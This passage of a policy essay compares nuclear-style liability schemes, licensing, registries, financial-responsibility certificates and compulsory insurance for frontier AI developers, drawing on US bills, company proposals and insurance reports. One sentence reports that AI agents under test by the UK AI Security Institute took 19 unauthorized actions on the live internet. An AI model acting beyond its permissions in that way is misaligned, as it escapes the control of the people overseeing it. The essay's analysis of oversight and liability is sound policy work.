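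The FRONTIER Act includes a small piece of legal channeling. It would protect the auditor from liability much as the Paris Convention protects a nuclear supplier, but unlike the convention, it would not make anyone else strictly liable or require insurance. Suppose a model that passed its latest assessment helps criminals poison a city's water, and businesses lose $3 billion. They could sue the developer under state tort law, and perhaps the company that supplied the model to the criminals. If neither could pay, the businesses could not recover their losses from the auditor, because it would be immune.

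Immunity also weakens the auditor's motive to be careful. A licensed auditor would pay nothing after a disaster, unlike the insurers that Trout expects to inspect developers, so the bill relies on the threat of revoking the auditor's license. The under secretary must revoke it if the models the auditor verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Revocation would end the auditor's business in this field, but only after the failure had come to light.

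OpenAI's June blueprint also proposes annual audits. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) doubts that private auditors are the best choice. The industry to certify them doesn't exist yet, and with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do the audits faster and more independently.

### Powers to stop a model

A license lets the government withhold permission in advance. Several proposals would instead let developers go ahead and give officials a way to intervene.

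The most detailed is in the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would go like this:

1. The secretary serves a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
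3. The secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

Courts could review a final order, but until one was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the daily penalty for failing to register, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

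This power resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to suspend a license, but the grounds are much narrower. The commission can suspend a reactor's license because its insurance has lapsed. An emergency order requires a present or impending catastrophe, so the secretary could not issue one against a developer merely because it could not pay for the harm it might cause.

In an August digest of AI news, MINT Research lists the bill among Washington's responses to a series of incidents that summer. In one, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. The digest also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would impose a technical duty on developers to be able to shut down their own systems, but would not give anyone a license or an insurance policy.

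In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September Reuters report on it. Under the reported terms, developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. When the report appeared, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The duty of care could help victims if courts let them sue for a breach, but the reported terms would not ensure that developers could pay damages.

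The companies differ over how much power the government should have. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release, but the center could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the center's staffing would limit how effective the requirement could be, since an agency that could not keep up with new models would in effect approve them.

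Anthropic has proposed more than one version of federal oversight. In June 2026 it proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse releases that failed. In October a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress became public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that the government could block a model only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that evaluators would need no license and that officials would first have to convince a court that the risk was imminent. Anthropic maintains that the bill reflects its June proposals, but a regulator that must win a court case has less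 control than one whose approval a developer needs before release.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power over training would be closer to a nuclear construction permit than anything in the October bill, because the government could act before the dangerous model existed. The published proposals do not pair that power with insurance.

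### Proposals for a license, and the export controls that already work like one

The clearest proposal for a federal license, and one of the oldest, is the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an outline that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Licensees would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework also called for private rights of action, so that injured people could sue AI companies. It combined licensing with liability, as nuclear law does, but did not include nuclear law's required insurance, industry-wide compensation pool or cap on liability. Congress has not enacted it.

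Two years later the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated with the tests could release its model even if the results were poor, so the requirement is stricter than a registry but weaker than a license. The bill would not extend the department's nuclear indemnity to AI developers.

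The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a license before sending specified technology to another country. The department can impose this requirement by publishing a rule for everyone or by notifying a single company. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. In 2026, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic models.

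An export license has the main legal features of a nuclear license: exporting a controlled item without one is unlawful, the government can refuse it, and it can carry conditions. But Congress designed export controls to protect national security and foreign policy. They are a poor base for a liability scheme because they control where a technology goes without ensuring that its owner can pay for an accident. A developer that sold a model only to American customers might never need a license, even if the model could do great harm in the United States.

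The FRONTIER Act would narrow this power. Its emergency orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, though they could presumably still use them for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from a rival country's military.

### What the administration and Congress want from liability

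The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements to licensing. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced a safety pact with AI companies. The pact carries no penalties and leaves the companies to police themselves, according to *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that current US law can do this when an AI agent causes harm by acting on its own.

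The administration has also rejected liability protection for developers. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he repeated that the government would not serve as a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

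Three days before the hearing, Amodei had asked for a different waiver. Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, describes it as a narrow exception to antitrust law that would let competing labs discuss safety standards. It would not reduce what a developer owes to people it injures. Bessent objected to both waivers, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also urged suspicion of the antitrust request.

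Bessent's position would make a full copy of Price-Anderson hard to pass, but some parts would be easier to pass than others. A federal indemnity conflicts with his position most obviously, because taxpayers would pay a developer's damages. A liability cap would also be hard to defend against the charge that it shields developers, even if Congress set it at or above the most any developer could pay. Compulsory insurance and an industry pool fit the administration's stated aim much better, because they would leave developers liable and make it more likely that developers could pay.

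Illinois SB 3444, which is separate from the audit law, would provide the kind of protection that Bessent opposes. It would keep developers from being held liable for "critical harms," including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Wright, citing an April article in Wired, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill would limit liability as nuclear law does, but without the rest of the nuclear system. Unless a fund came with it, victims of the worst accidents would have less chance of compensation than victims of small ones. OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, accepts liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor." Khan calls this provision the hardest to pin down, because the blueprint states it as a single principle and doesn't define "severe." A company could also oppose a blanket exemption and still ask for a narrower one.

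Democrats in Congress are taking the opposite approach. On October 7, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft addresses harm caused by a developer's agent, the case that troubles the experts. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. Neither report mentions an insurance requirement.

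Interest in strict liability for developers is also growing. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses. The last effect is plausible because a developer that had to pay for its customers' accidents might prefer to run those businesses itself. Channeling liability to the developer could have the same effects.

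Neither strict liability nor easier lawsuits would give victims more money if the developer is judgment-proof and uninsured.

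## Would a registry be enough, or is a license needed?

A registry would not be enough to run a scheme like Price-Anderson, but much of the scheme could work without a license. Congress could channel liability to frontier developers just by defining who counts as one. Compulsory insurance and an industry pool would also require each firm to hold a certificate of financial responsibility before it could operate, as official proof that it can pay for harm up to a set sum. A license to train or deploy models would be hard to avoid only if Congress capped liability at a low figure or wanted to control the release of model weights.

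The certificate is technically a narrow license, because operating without one is unlawful. Officials examine only a firm's finances before granting a certificate, but for a full license they also examine its models and safety practices and can refuse permission because of what they find.

Advocates of governing frontier AI through insurers have mostly not compared that approach with licensing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for the approach but offers no in-depth comparison. The table below compares four instruments, each in its simplest form, against the functions of the nuclear license, including its support for the liability cap. Congress could add duties to any of them, but a registry that refused uninsured firms would in effect be a certificate.

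| Job of the nuclear license | Definition | Registry | Certificate | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the payer | Yes, but courts may have to confirm it after an accident | Yes, in advance | Yes, in advance | Yes, in advance |
| Fix the covered activity | In general terms | Only as the firm describes it | Through the policy behind it | Through its conditions |
| Stop an uninsured firm | No | No | Yes | Yes, if insurance is a condition |
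| Open the firm to inspection | No | No | By the insurer, if there is one | By the government |
| Supply the pool's members | No, someone has to find them | Yes | Yes, and it tests whether they can pay | Yes |
| Support a low liability cap | No | No | No | Yes, if officials enforce it |

### Channeling needs only a definition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, shows how far a definition can go. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026. The bill applies to anyone who has conducted or directed a training run above 10^26 operations and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. These developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

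- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted on its own. The bill contains no license, registry, insurance requirement or liability cap.

The bill also exempts others around the developer, including cloud providers, toolmakers, universities, end users, and companies that deploy, resell or build on the model. A developer could not shift the cost back to them by contract, because the bill voids any clause that makes someone else indemnify the developer.

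The exemption covers only liability "under this Act." A hospital that used the model carelessly could still face an ordinary negligence suit, and the bill gives it no insurance or indemnity for that. The channeling is therefore partial. A legislature that wanted the full legal channeling of the Paris Convention could achieve it without an agency, by adding a sentence that bars all other claims for the same harm.

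Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a California study of frontier AI, that insurance without liability will not make companies pay for the harm they cause. A firm that owes victims nothing has little to insure. Lawmakers therefore need a liability rule before they require insurance, and the model bill supplies one.

Relying on a definition leaves courts much to settle after a disaster. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing power a developer used. Under the bill, a model also counts as a frontier model only if it can cause catastrophic harm, which a developer could dispute. Because deaths can accumulate over twelve months, the first bereaved families might not know whether the law applies to them. Insurers and pool members need to know which firms are covered before an accident happens. A registry would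 settle that, but not whether those firms can pay.

### Stopping an uninsured firm

Oil shipping shows how a financial requirement can stop a business without anyone judging its safety. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports plummeted without a blockade of any port.

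The rule works because ports check certificates. Frontier developers don't pass through ports, but they depend on data centers and business customers, and Congress could forbid both to deal with a developer that has no certificate. Customers couldn't enforce this if a developer kept its best model for its own use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies may do this for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A data center could still check for a certificate, but only if the developer rents its computers from someone else. If the developer owns its data centers, the government would have to check.

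*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) makes the best case that an insurance requirement would be enough. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard conduct rules. Insurers would judge the models with their own money at stake, so officials would not need to know which models are safe.

That understates the difficulty of choosing the minimum. Weil would vary it with the developer's circumstances, and officials would struggle to do that without estimating how much damage different models could cause. The Federal Aviation Administration has to make such an estimate for each rocket launch. A flat amount would avoid the problem, but it would treat a modest model the same as a very dangerous one.

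The government could get better estimates without licensing anyone. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an annual exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the program have had to take part since 2017, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would give officials figures for setting a minimum, although insurers would be estimating the effects of failures that few of them understand.

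Setting the insurance requirement too high could also stop every developer. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has at most about $300 million of cover, and the new specialist AI policies are limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. If Congress required $1 billion now, every developer that could not prove it had the money itself might have to close. Price-Anderson avoids this by requiring reactor owners to carry only as much insurance as insurers will sell on reasonable terms. Copying that rule would keep developers in business, but the public's protection would then depend on how much cover insurers were willing to sell.

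### Copies and modified models

A nuclear indemnity agreement is tied to a stated location. A model can run in thousands of places at once, and other companies can change it, so the law has to describe the covered activity in some other way.

The model bill would make all frontier developers in an AI model's "chain of development" jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The developers could then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or descendant of the model within five years of release.

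Suppose a company with $20 million removes the safeguards from a published model and sells the result, and a buyer uses it to shut down a port. The company has never done a training run above 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier developer and owes nothing under the bill. The original developer would have to pay if a court found the misuse foreseeable. Victims would then have a richer defendant, but the company that removed the safeguards would face only ordinary tort claims.

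The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, instead adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run when measuring a model against the threshold. Read literally, this means the company in the example would have trained a frontier model with a few days' work, because the original developer's computing would count toward the total. The bill's heavier duties still would not apply to the company, since they cover only developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending.

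A certificate could leave most of these distinctions to the insurance policy. Weil proposes that policies cover the developer's operations as a whole, as workers' compensation insurance does, with the premium adjusted as those operations change. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish weights or an unexpected jump in capability would lead the insurer to reassess the risk, but routine updates would not. An agency could write similar triggers into a license, but an insurer can change its contract at the next renewal without a rulemaking.

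The policy would still cover only the people it names. Price-Anderson extends coverage to "any other person" who may be liable, but an AI insurer would probably resist covering everyone who ever altered a published model. Customers' own policies may not fill the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by 37 people from insurers, AI companies and research institutions, advises insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those caused by failures at an upstream model provider. If insurers follow that advice, the developer's policy may be the only one that covers losses when a shared model fails. With either a registry or a license, a statute would have to specify which downstream parties that policy must cover.

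### Who gets to inspect

Insurers can write inspection rights into their policies. Weil expects them to keep monitoring a developer while a policy runs and to make further cover conditional on fixing safety problems. These rights come from a contract, so they need no license, but they last only as long as the developer chooses to keep the policy.

If an AI statute copied Price-Anderson's self-insurance option, the wealthiest developers could meet the requirement without letting an insurer inspect them. A reactor owner that chose this option would still face the licensing agency's inspectors. If AI developers needed only a certificate and not a license, Congress would have to close the option or give someone else the right to inspect self-insured developers.

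Insurers would also lack information that only the government has. Trout and colleagues suggest that agencies could give them summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The government would first need access to the model. A license condition could require developers to provide it, but so could a compulsory testing law like the one Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed.

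### A pool and a liability cap need more

A registry could give the government a list of pool members, and the government could collect from them through a tax, as it does in the vaccine program. Collecting a retrospective premium would be harder because it falls due only after a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier developer, whoever caused it. Members might owe the money just as their customers were leaving and their investors were refusing to lend. A registry would not address this risk, but a certificate could require members to show in advance that they could pay, or to post security.

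One form of security is a catastrophe bond. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest for taking the risk, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover "as a licensing condition." The condition would work equally well on a certificate, because it concerns money, not model safety. However, the market for these bonds may be too small to provide much of the cover. In cyber insurance, they provide only about 0.5%.

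A liability cap is different. Congress can cap liability with a sentence, as it did for sellers of antiterrorism technology, but the cap may make developers less careful. Take again the hypothetical developer worth $50 billion, which can spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. What it gains from that precaution depends on the rule:

| Liability rule | Value of the precaution to the developer |
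|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | $0.5 billion |
| $15 billion cap, about the size of the nuclear fund | $0.15 billion |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured at a price that reflects the risk | $2 billion |

The precaution pays for itself only under the last rule, which is why Trout argues for a cap well above the developer's own worth. But no insurer could sell $200 billion of cover. Trout and colleagues think the industry could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if it coordinates. CSIS reports that their version of the nuclear scheme would have about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions.

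A cap set to match that money would put the developer in the middle row, with less reason to be careful than if there were no scheme. Something other than liability would have to replace that lost incentive. In nuclear law, that is the licensing process, as Chief Justice Burger argued in defending the cap. Under the antiterrorism law, it is the official review of each technology. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring insurance and leaving liability above the insured amount uncapped, as it did for rocket launches, and then a certificate would be enough.

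### Why revoking a license is weaker for AI

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspends a reactor's license, the reactor shuts down. The government can similarly cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's own computers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

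Revoking a license could stop the developer from training its next model, but anyone who had already downloaded the published weights of a dangerous model could go on using, copying and changing them. Nuclear cover can end once the radioactive material has left the site, but cover for a published model would have no equivalent end point, because nobody could certify that every copy was gone.

Any control over published weights therefore has to come before their release. A license could require the developer to get permission to release them. A certificate could require only that the developer buy cover in advance for the whole period in which it remains liable. The model bill's five-year limit would help, because an insurer could price cover with a fixed end date. Yearly policies would not be enough, because the developer could go out of business or let its cover lapse in the second year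 while copies of the model were still running.

Revocation is also awkward when the developer can switch the model off. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of general-purpose models. Withdrawing one provider's license could disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might therefore hesitate to do it, and the developer would know that. A threat to refuse permission for the developer's next model is more believable, because refusal would disrupt far fewer people.

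### Licensing in the backstop proposals

Several authors want the government to back AI insurance and cite Price-Anderson as a precedent. They have written much less about the license that the nuclear scheme depends on.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In an earlier draft (2025), the pool would absorb smaller, recurring losses, unlike the nuclear pool. The draft rejects "predictive licensing regimes," presumably meaning permission based on a forecast of what a model might do, and relies instead on "adaptive eligibility criteria." Their effect would depend on what a developer lost by failing them. If it lost only the federal reinsurance, it could continue with private insurance. If nobody would sell it the compulsory insurance, it would have to stop, and the criteria would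 in effect be license conditions.

Trout and colleagues discuss four ways to cover an AI catastrophe, none of which is a license. Developers could form a mutual, which is an insurer they own together, or sell catastrophe bonds. Lawmakers could create special liability rules, perhaps making the developer strictly and exclusively liable. The government could cover losses above the private layers and ask for security measures, transparency or premiums in return.

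The government may have little leverage in that bargain because, as the same report observes, governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue important industries after a disaster. A developer that expects a free rescue has little reason to accept the conditions of a paid one unless the law requires it to.

The think tank CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a layered backstop but wait to use it until there is better data on losses. The law would specify which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. As a warning, CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and wasn't settled until January 2024. Under the CSIS plan, the official would certify events rather than firms. To oversee firms, CSIS proposes licensing outside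 auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would. The research was funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this approach to auditing.

The federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982, although both of these reports describe the federal government as a backstop to the nuclear industry's own layers of coverage. A federal layer above an AI pool would therefore go beyond what large reactors have today, which strengthens the case for attaching conditions to it.

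*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) considers a wider range of products, including risk-management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles. It proposes a scheme similar to Price-Anderson, with a pricing model and "necessary oversight," and its abstract does not mention a license. Regulators already decide whether companies may sell many medical devices or run driverless cars on public roads, so a scheme could be tied to existing permissions in those fields, but there is no equivalent permission for general-purpose models.

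Kierans and colleagues come closer to proposing a license. They suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices, "following the lead" of Price-Anderson, and that a liability cap could persuade developers to adopt such practices voluntarily. The nuclear precedent supports this only loosely, because the safety rules came from the separate licensing law of 1954 and reactor owners cannot avoid them by giving up the cap. The antiterrorism law is a better model for their proposal because it rewards sellers that volunteer for review.

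### Objections to licensing developers

Licensing could protect companies that already have licenses from competition. They can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over large revenues, and they can lobby for license conditions that newcomers will struggle to meet. A high threshold for requiring a license would exempt small firms, but a well-funded challenger just above it would still need one.

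Insurance has the same weakness, though. Existing developers would own the mutual that Trout and colleagues describe, so they could set the terms for a new competitor. If cover were compulsory and only the mutual sold it, they could keep that competitor out of the market. An agency that refused a license would normally have to give reasons and defend them in court, but a mutual would have to do so only if the law required it.

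Another worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Weil raises a version of this worry about licensed auditors. Developers would choose and pay them, as banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, so lenient auditors would get more work. CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no supervisor, whereas these auditors would need a public license and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove one conflict of interest but not the one Weil describes, because auditors would still want developers to hire them again.

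Weil adds that a government able to second-guess the auditors' technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful firms would have much less need of auditors. The same point counts against a developer license if the government cannot build such an agency. It is also a good reason to prefer insurers for the losses they can afford to pay. For the largest disasters, Weil concedes that an insurer would itself be judgment-proof and so would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal therefore keeps some public oversight of those risks, which are the ones that prompted talk of a nuclear-style scheme.

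Politicians can also misuse a license, and events in 2026 suggest they may be able to misuse similar powers without a licensing law. On June 2 a presidential order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system. It warns that officials working in secret could favor political allies or firms in which they have a stake. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. These events weaken the argument that Congress can keep the government out of release decisions by declining to pass a licensing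 law.

A more practical difficulty is that license reviews could be too slow. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, so a year-long review would end three doublings after it began. They argue that conventional regulation tends to arrive too early or too late, while insurers can start pricing a risk at any time. The GPT-5.6 clearance took only twelve days from the limited launch, but officials were not following a published standard or holding hearings. Licensing the developer instead of each model would save time, since the agency could review only the major changes that would also lead an insurer to reassess a policy.

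Finally, a license may look like official approval. Customers might take it as proof that a model is safe, and a developer might offer it in court as proof of care. Some federal courts already treat compliance with radiation limits as a complete defense to negligence claims. An Ohio bill would give AI companies a weaker protection, presuming that a company is not liable for a harm if a licensed auditor has verified its system against that kind of risk. Weil objects that such protections give companies a reason to do only what is needed to qualify for them.

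Congress could prevent the legal part of this problem by stating that a license is no defense. Strict liability would have much the same effect. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a developer would owe the victims of a catastrophe even if it had followed every rule, so it could not avoid liability by citing its license as evidence of care.

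## Should cover be compulsory or chosen?

The owner of a large reactor can't opt out of Price-Anderson, because its operating license requires financial protection, including participation in the industry pool. Even after closing the plant, the owner remains bound until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees to release it.

Making cover compulsory matters more for the shared pool than for each site's own policy. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and adjusts each premium to what its engineers find, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so a careful owner can pay less. But the pool charges every reactor the same, so the owner of a well-run plant would have a reason to leave if the law allowed it.

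### A pool that safer firms can leave

When every member of a pool pays the same price, the safer members overpay and tend to leave, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In an invented example, ten frontier developers form a voluntary pool that will pay for a $15 billion accident at any of them. Eight have a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, and two have a 1% chance. Each safer firm adds $15 million a year to the pool's expected cost, and each riskier firm adds $150 million. The total is $420 million a year, or $42 million per firm if they split it equally.

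A safer firm is paying $42 million to cover an expected cost of $15 million, so it leaves. The pool loses $42 million of income but only $15 million of expected cost, and the price goes up for everyone who stayed:

| Safer firms in the pool | Riskier firms in the pool | Expected yearly cost | Price per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | $420 million | $42 million |
| 7 | 2 | $405 million | $45 million |
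| 5 | 2 | $375 million | $53.6 million |
| 2 | 2 | $330 million | $82.5 million |
| 0 | 2 | $300 million | $150 million |

The last two members owe $150 million each, which is what their own risk costs, and the other eight have no cover.

Real firms would probably not leave this neatly. Many companies will pay more than their expected loss to avoid a ruinous one, and membership might reassure customers. The pool could also set prices by risk, charging a safer firm $15 million and a riskier one $150 million. That would remove the reason to leave if the pool could tell them apart.

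Charging by risk does nothing about judgment-proof firms, however. Suppose each developer has $5 billion in assets. An uninsured firm can lose no more than that, so a safer firm's expected loss is $5 million a year. It would turn down even a fair premium of $15 million, because two-thirds of the money would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims. A riskier firm has an expected loss of $50 million a year and would turn down a fair premium of $150 million. In the equal-price pool, the riskier firms would stay at $42 million, but once three safer firms had left and the price had passed $50 million, they would leave too, and the pool would end up empty.

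These calculations assume that firms know how dangerous they are, but Trout's "winner's curse" suggests that the fastest developers may not. The term comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If a firm with a 1% chance of an accident believes its chance is 0.1%, it will think a fair premium is ten times too high. Frequent small accidents would correct that belief, but an accident expected once a century would come too late.

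Actual prices would put off nearly every developer. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. For one of the safer firms in the example, that is 60 to 100 times the expected loss, even assuming that any accident would use up the whole policy. The price reflects how little insurers know, but a developer confident of its own safety would consider it a bad deal.

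### When insurance makes firms safer

Compulsory cover could make firms less careful, because a firm that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. This problem is known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) offers a two-step test for whether insurance reduces harm anyway. The first step is to ask how distorted a firm's incentives are without insurance, since an insurer can improve little where firms already take proper care. The second is to ask whether the insurer has the means and the motive to correct those distortions by inspecting the firm, basing premiums on risk, setting safety conditions or refusing cover. Insurance makes firms safer if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

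For frontier AI, Trout was surprised to find in the first step that judgment-proofness mattered less than other distortions. Both Trout and Weil had treated it as the main problem. Trout took $20 billion as the most that insurers could plausibly cover for one company and asked which developers could pay that much themselves. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, or collapsed if their investors had lost confidence.

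Trout also asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not. That is only an intuition about two people. But the distortions that Trout ranks higher don't depend on a firm's wealth:

- Developers are racing for a market that may reward whoever gets there first.
- Each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefit.
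- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.
- Founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident.

None of these gives a developer a reason to buy insurance voluntarily, and overconfidence discourages developers from buying it. There is therefore still a case for making insurance compulsory, even if the leading developers have become rich enough to pay for a $20 billion accident.

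Some disasters would still bankrupt any developer. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no insurance mandate could cover a loss on that scale. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on US liability and insurance law, recommends larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks, alongside compulsory insurance for certain AI applications. Weil wants courts to award such damages after near misses, when the developer can still pay, and to set them in proportion to the catastrophe it nearly caused.

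### Which mandate?

Trout argues that a badly designed mandate would achieve very little, and contrasts two versions:

| | Weaker mandate | Stronger mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| How much cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
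| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover attacks with weapons of mass destruction and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Independent insurers with high financial ratings |

Under the weaker version, insurers would compete for customers by cutting prices and learn about the risk only as claims came in. With $2 billion at stake on each of a few policies, waiting for claims would be too risky, so they would have to study in advance how a model might cause a disaster.

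The rule on who may sell the cover is meant to exclude pure captives, which are insurance companies that insure only the parent company that owns them. Google and Microsoft already have them. If captives qualified, the richest developers would in effect insure themselves, and nobody outside the company would judge whether its precautions were good enough. Their smaller rivals would have to buy cover from insurers reluctant to sell it.

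A strict mandate works only if someone provides the insurance, and Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers, which could borrow their engineers and would return any surplus to them. If the developers failed to organize one, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that to cost more and do less for safety, and intends it partly as a threat to push developers toward the mutual.

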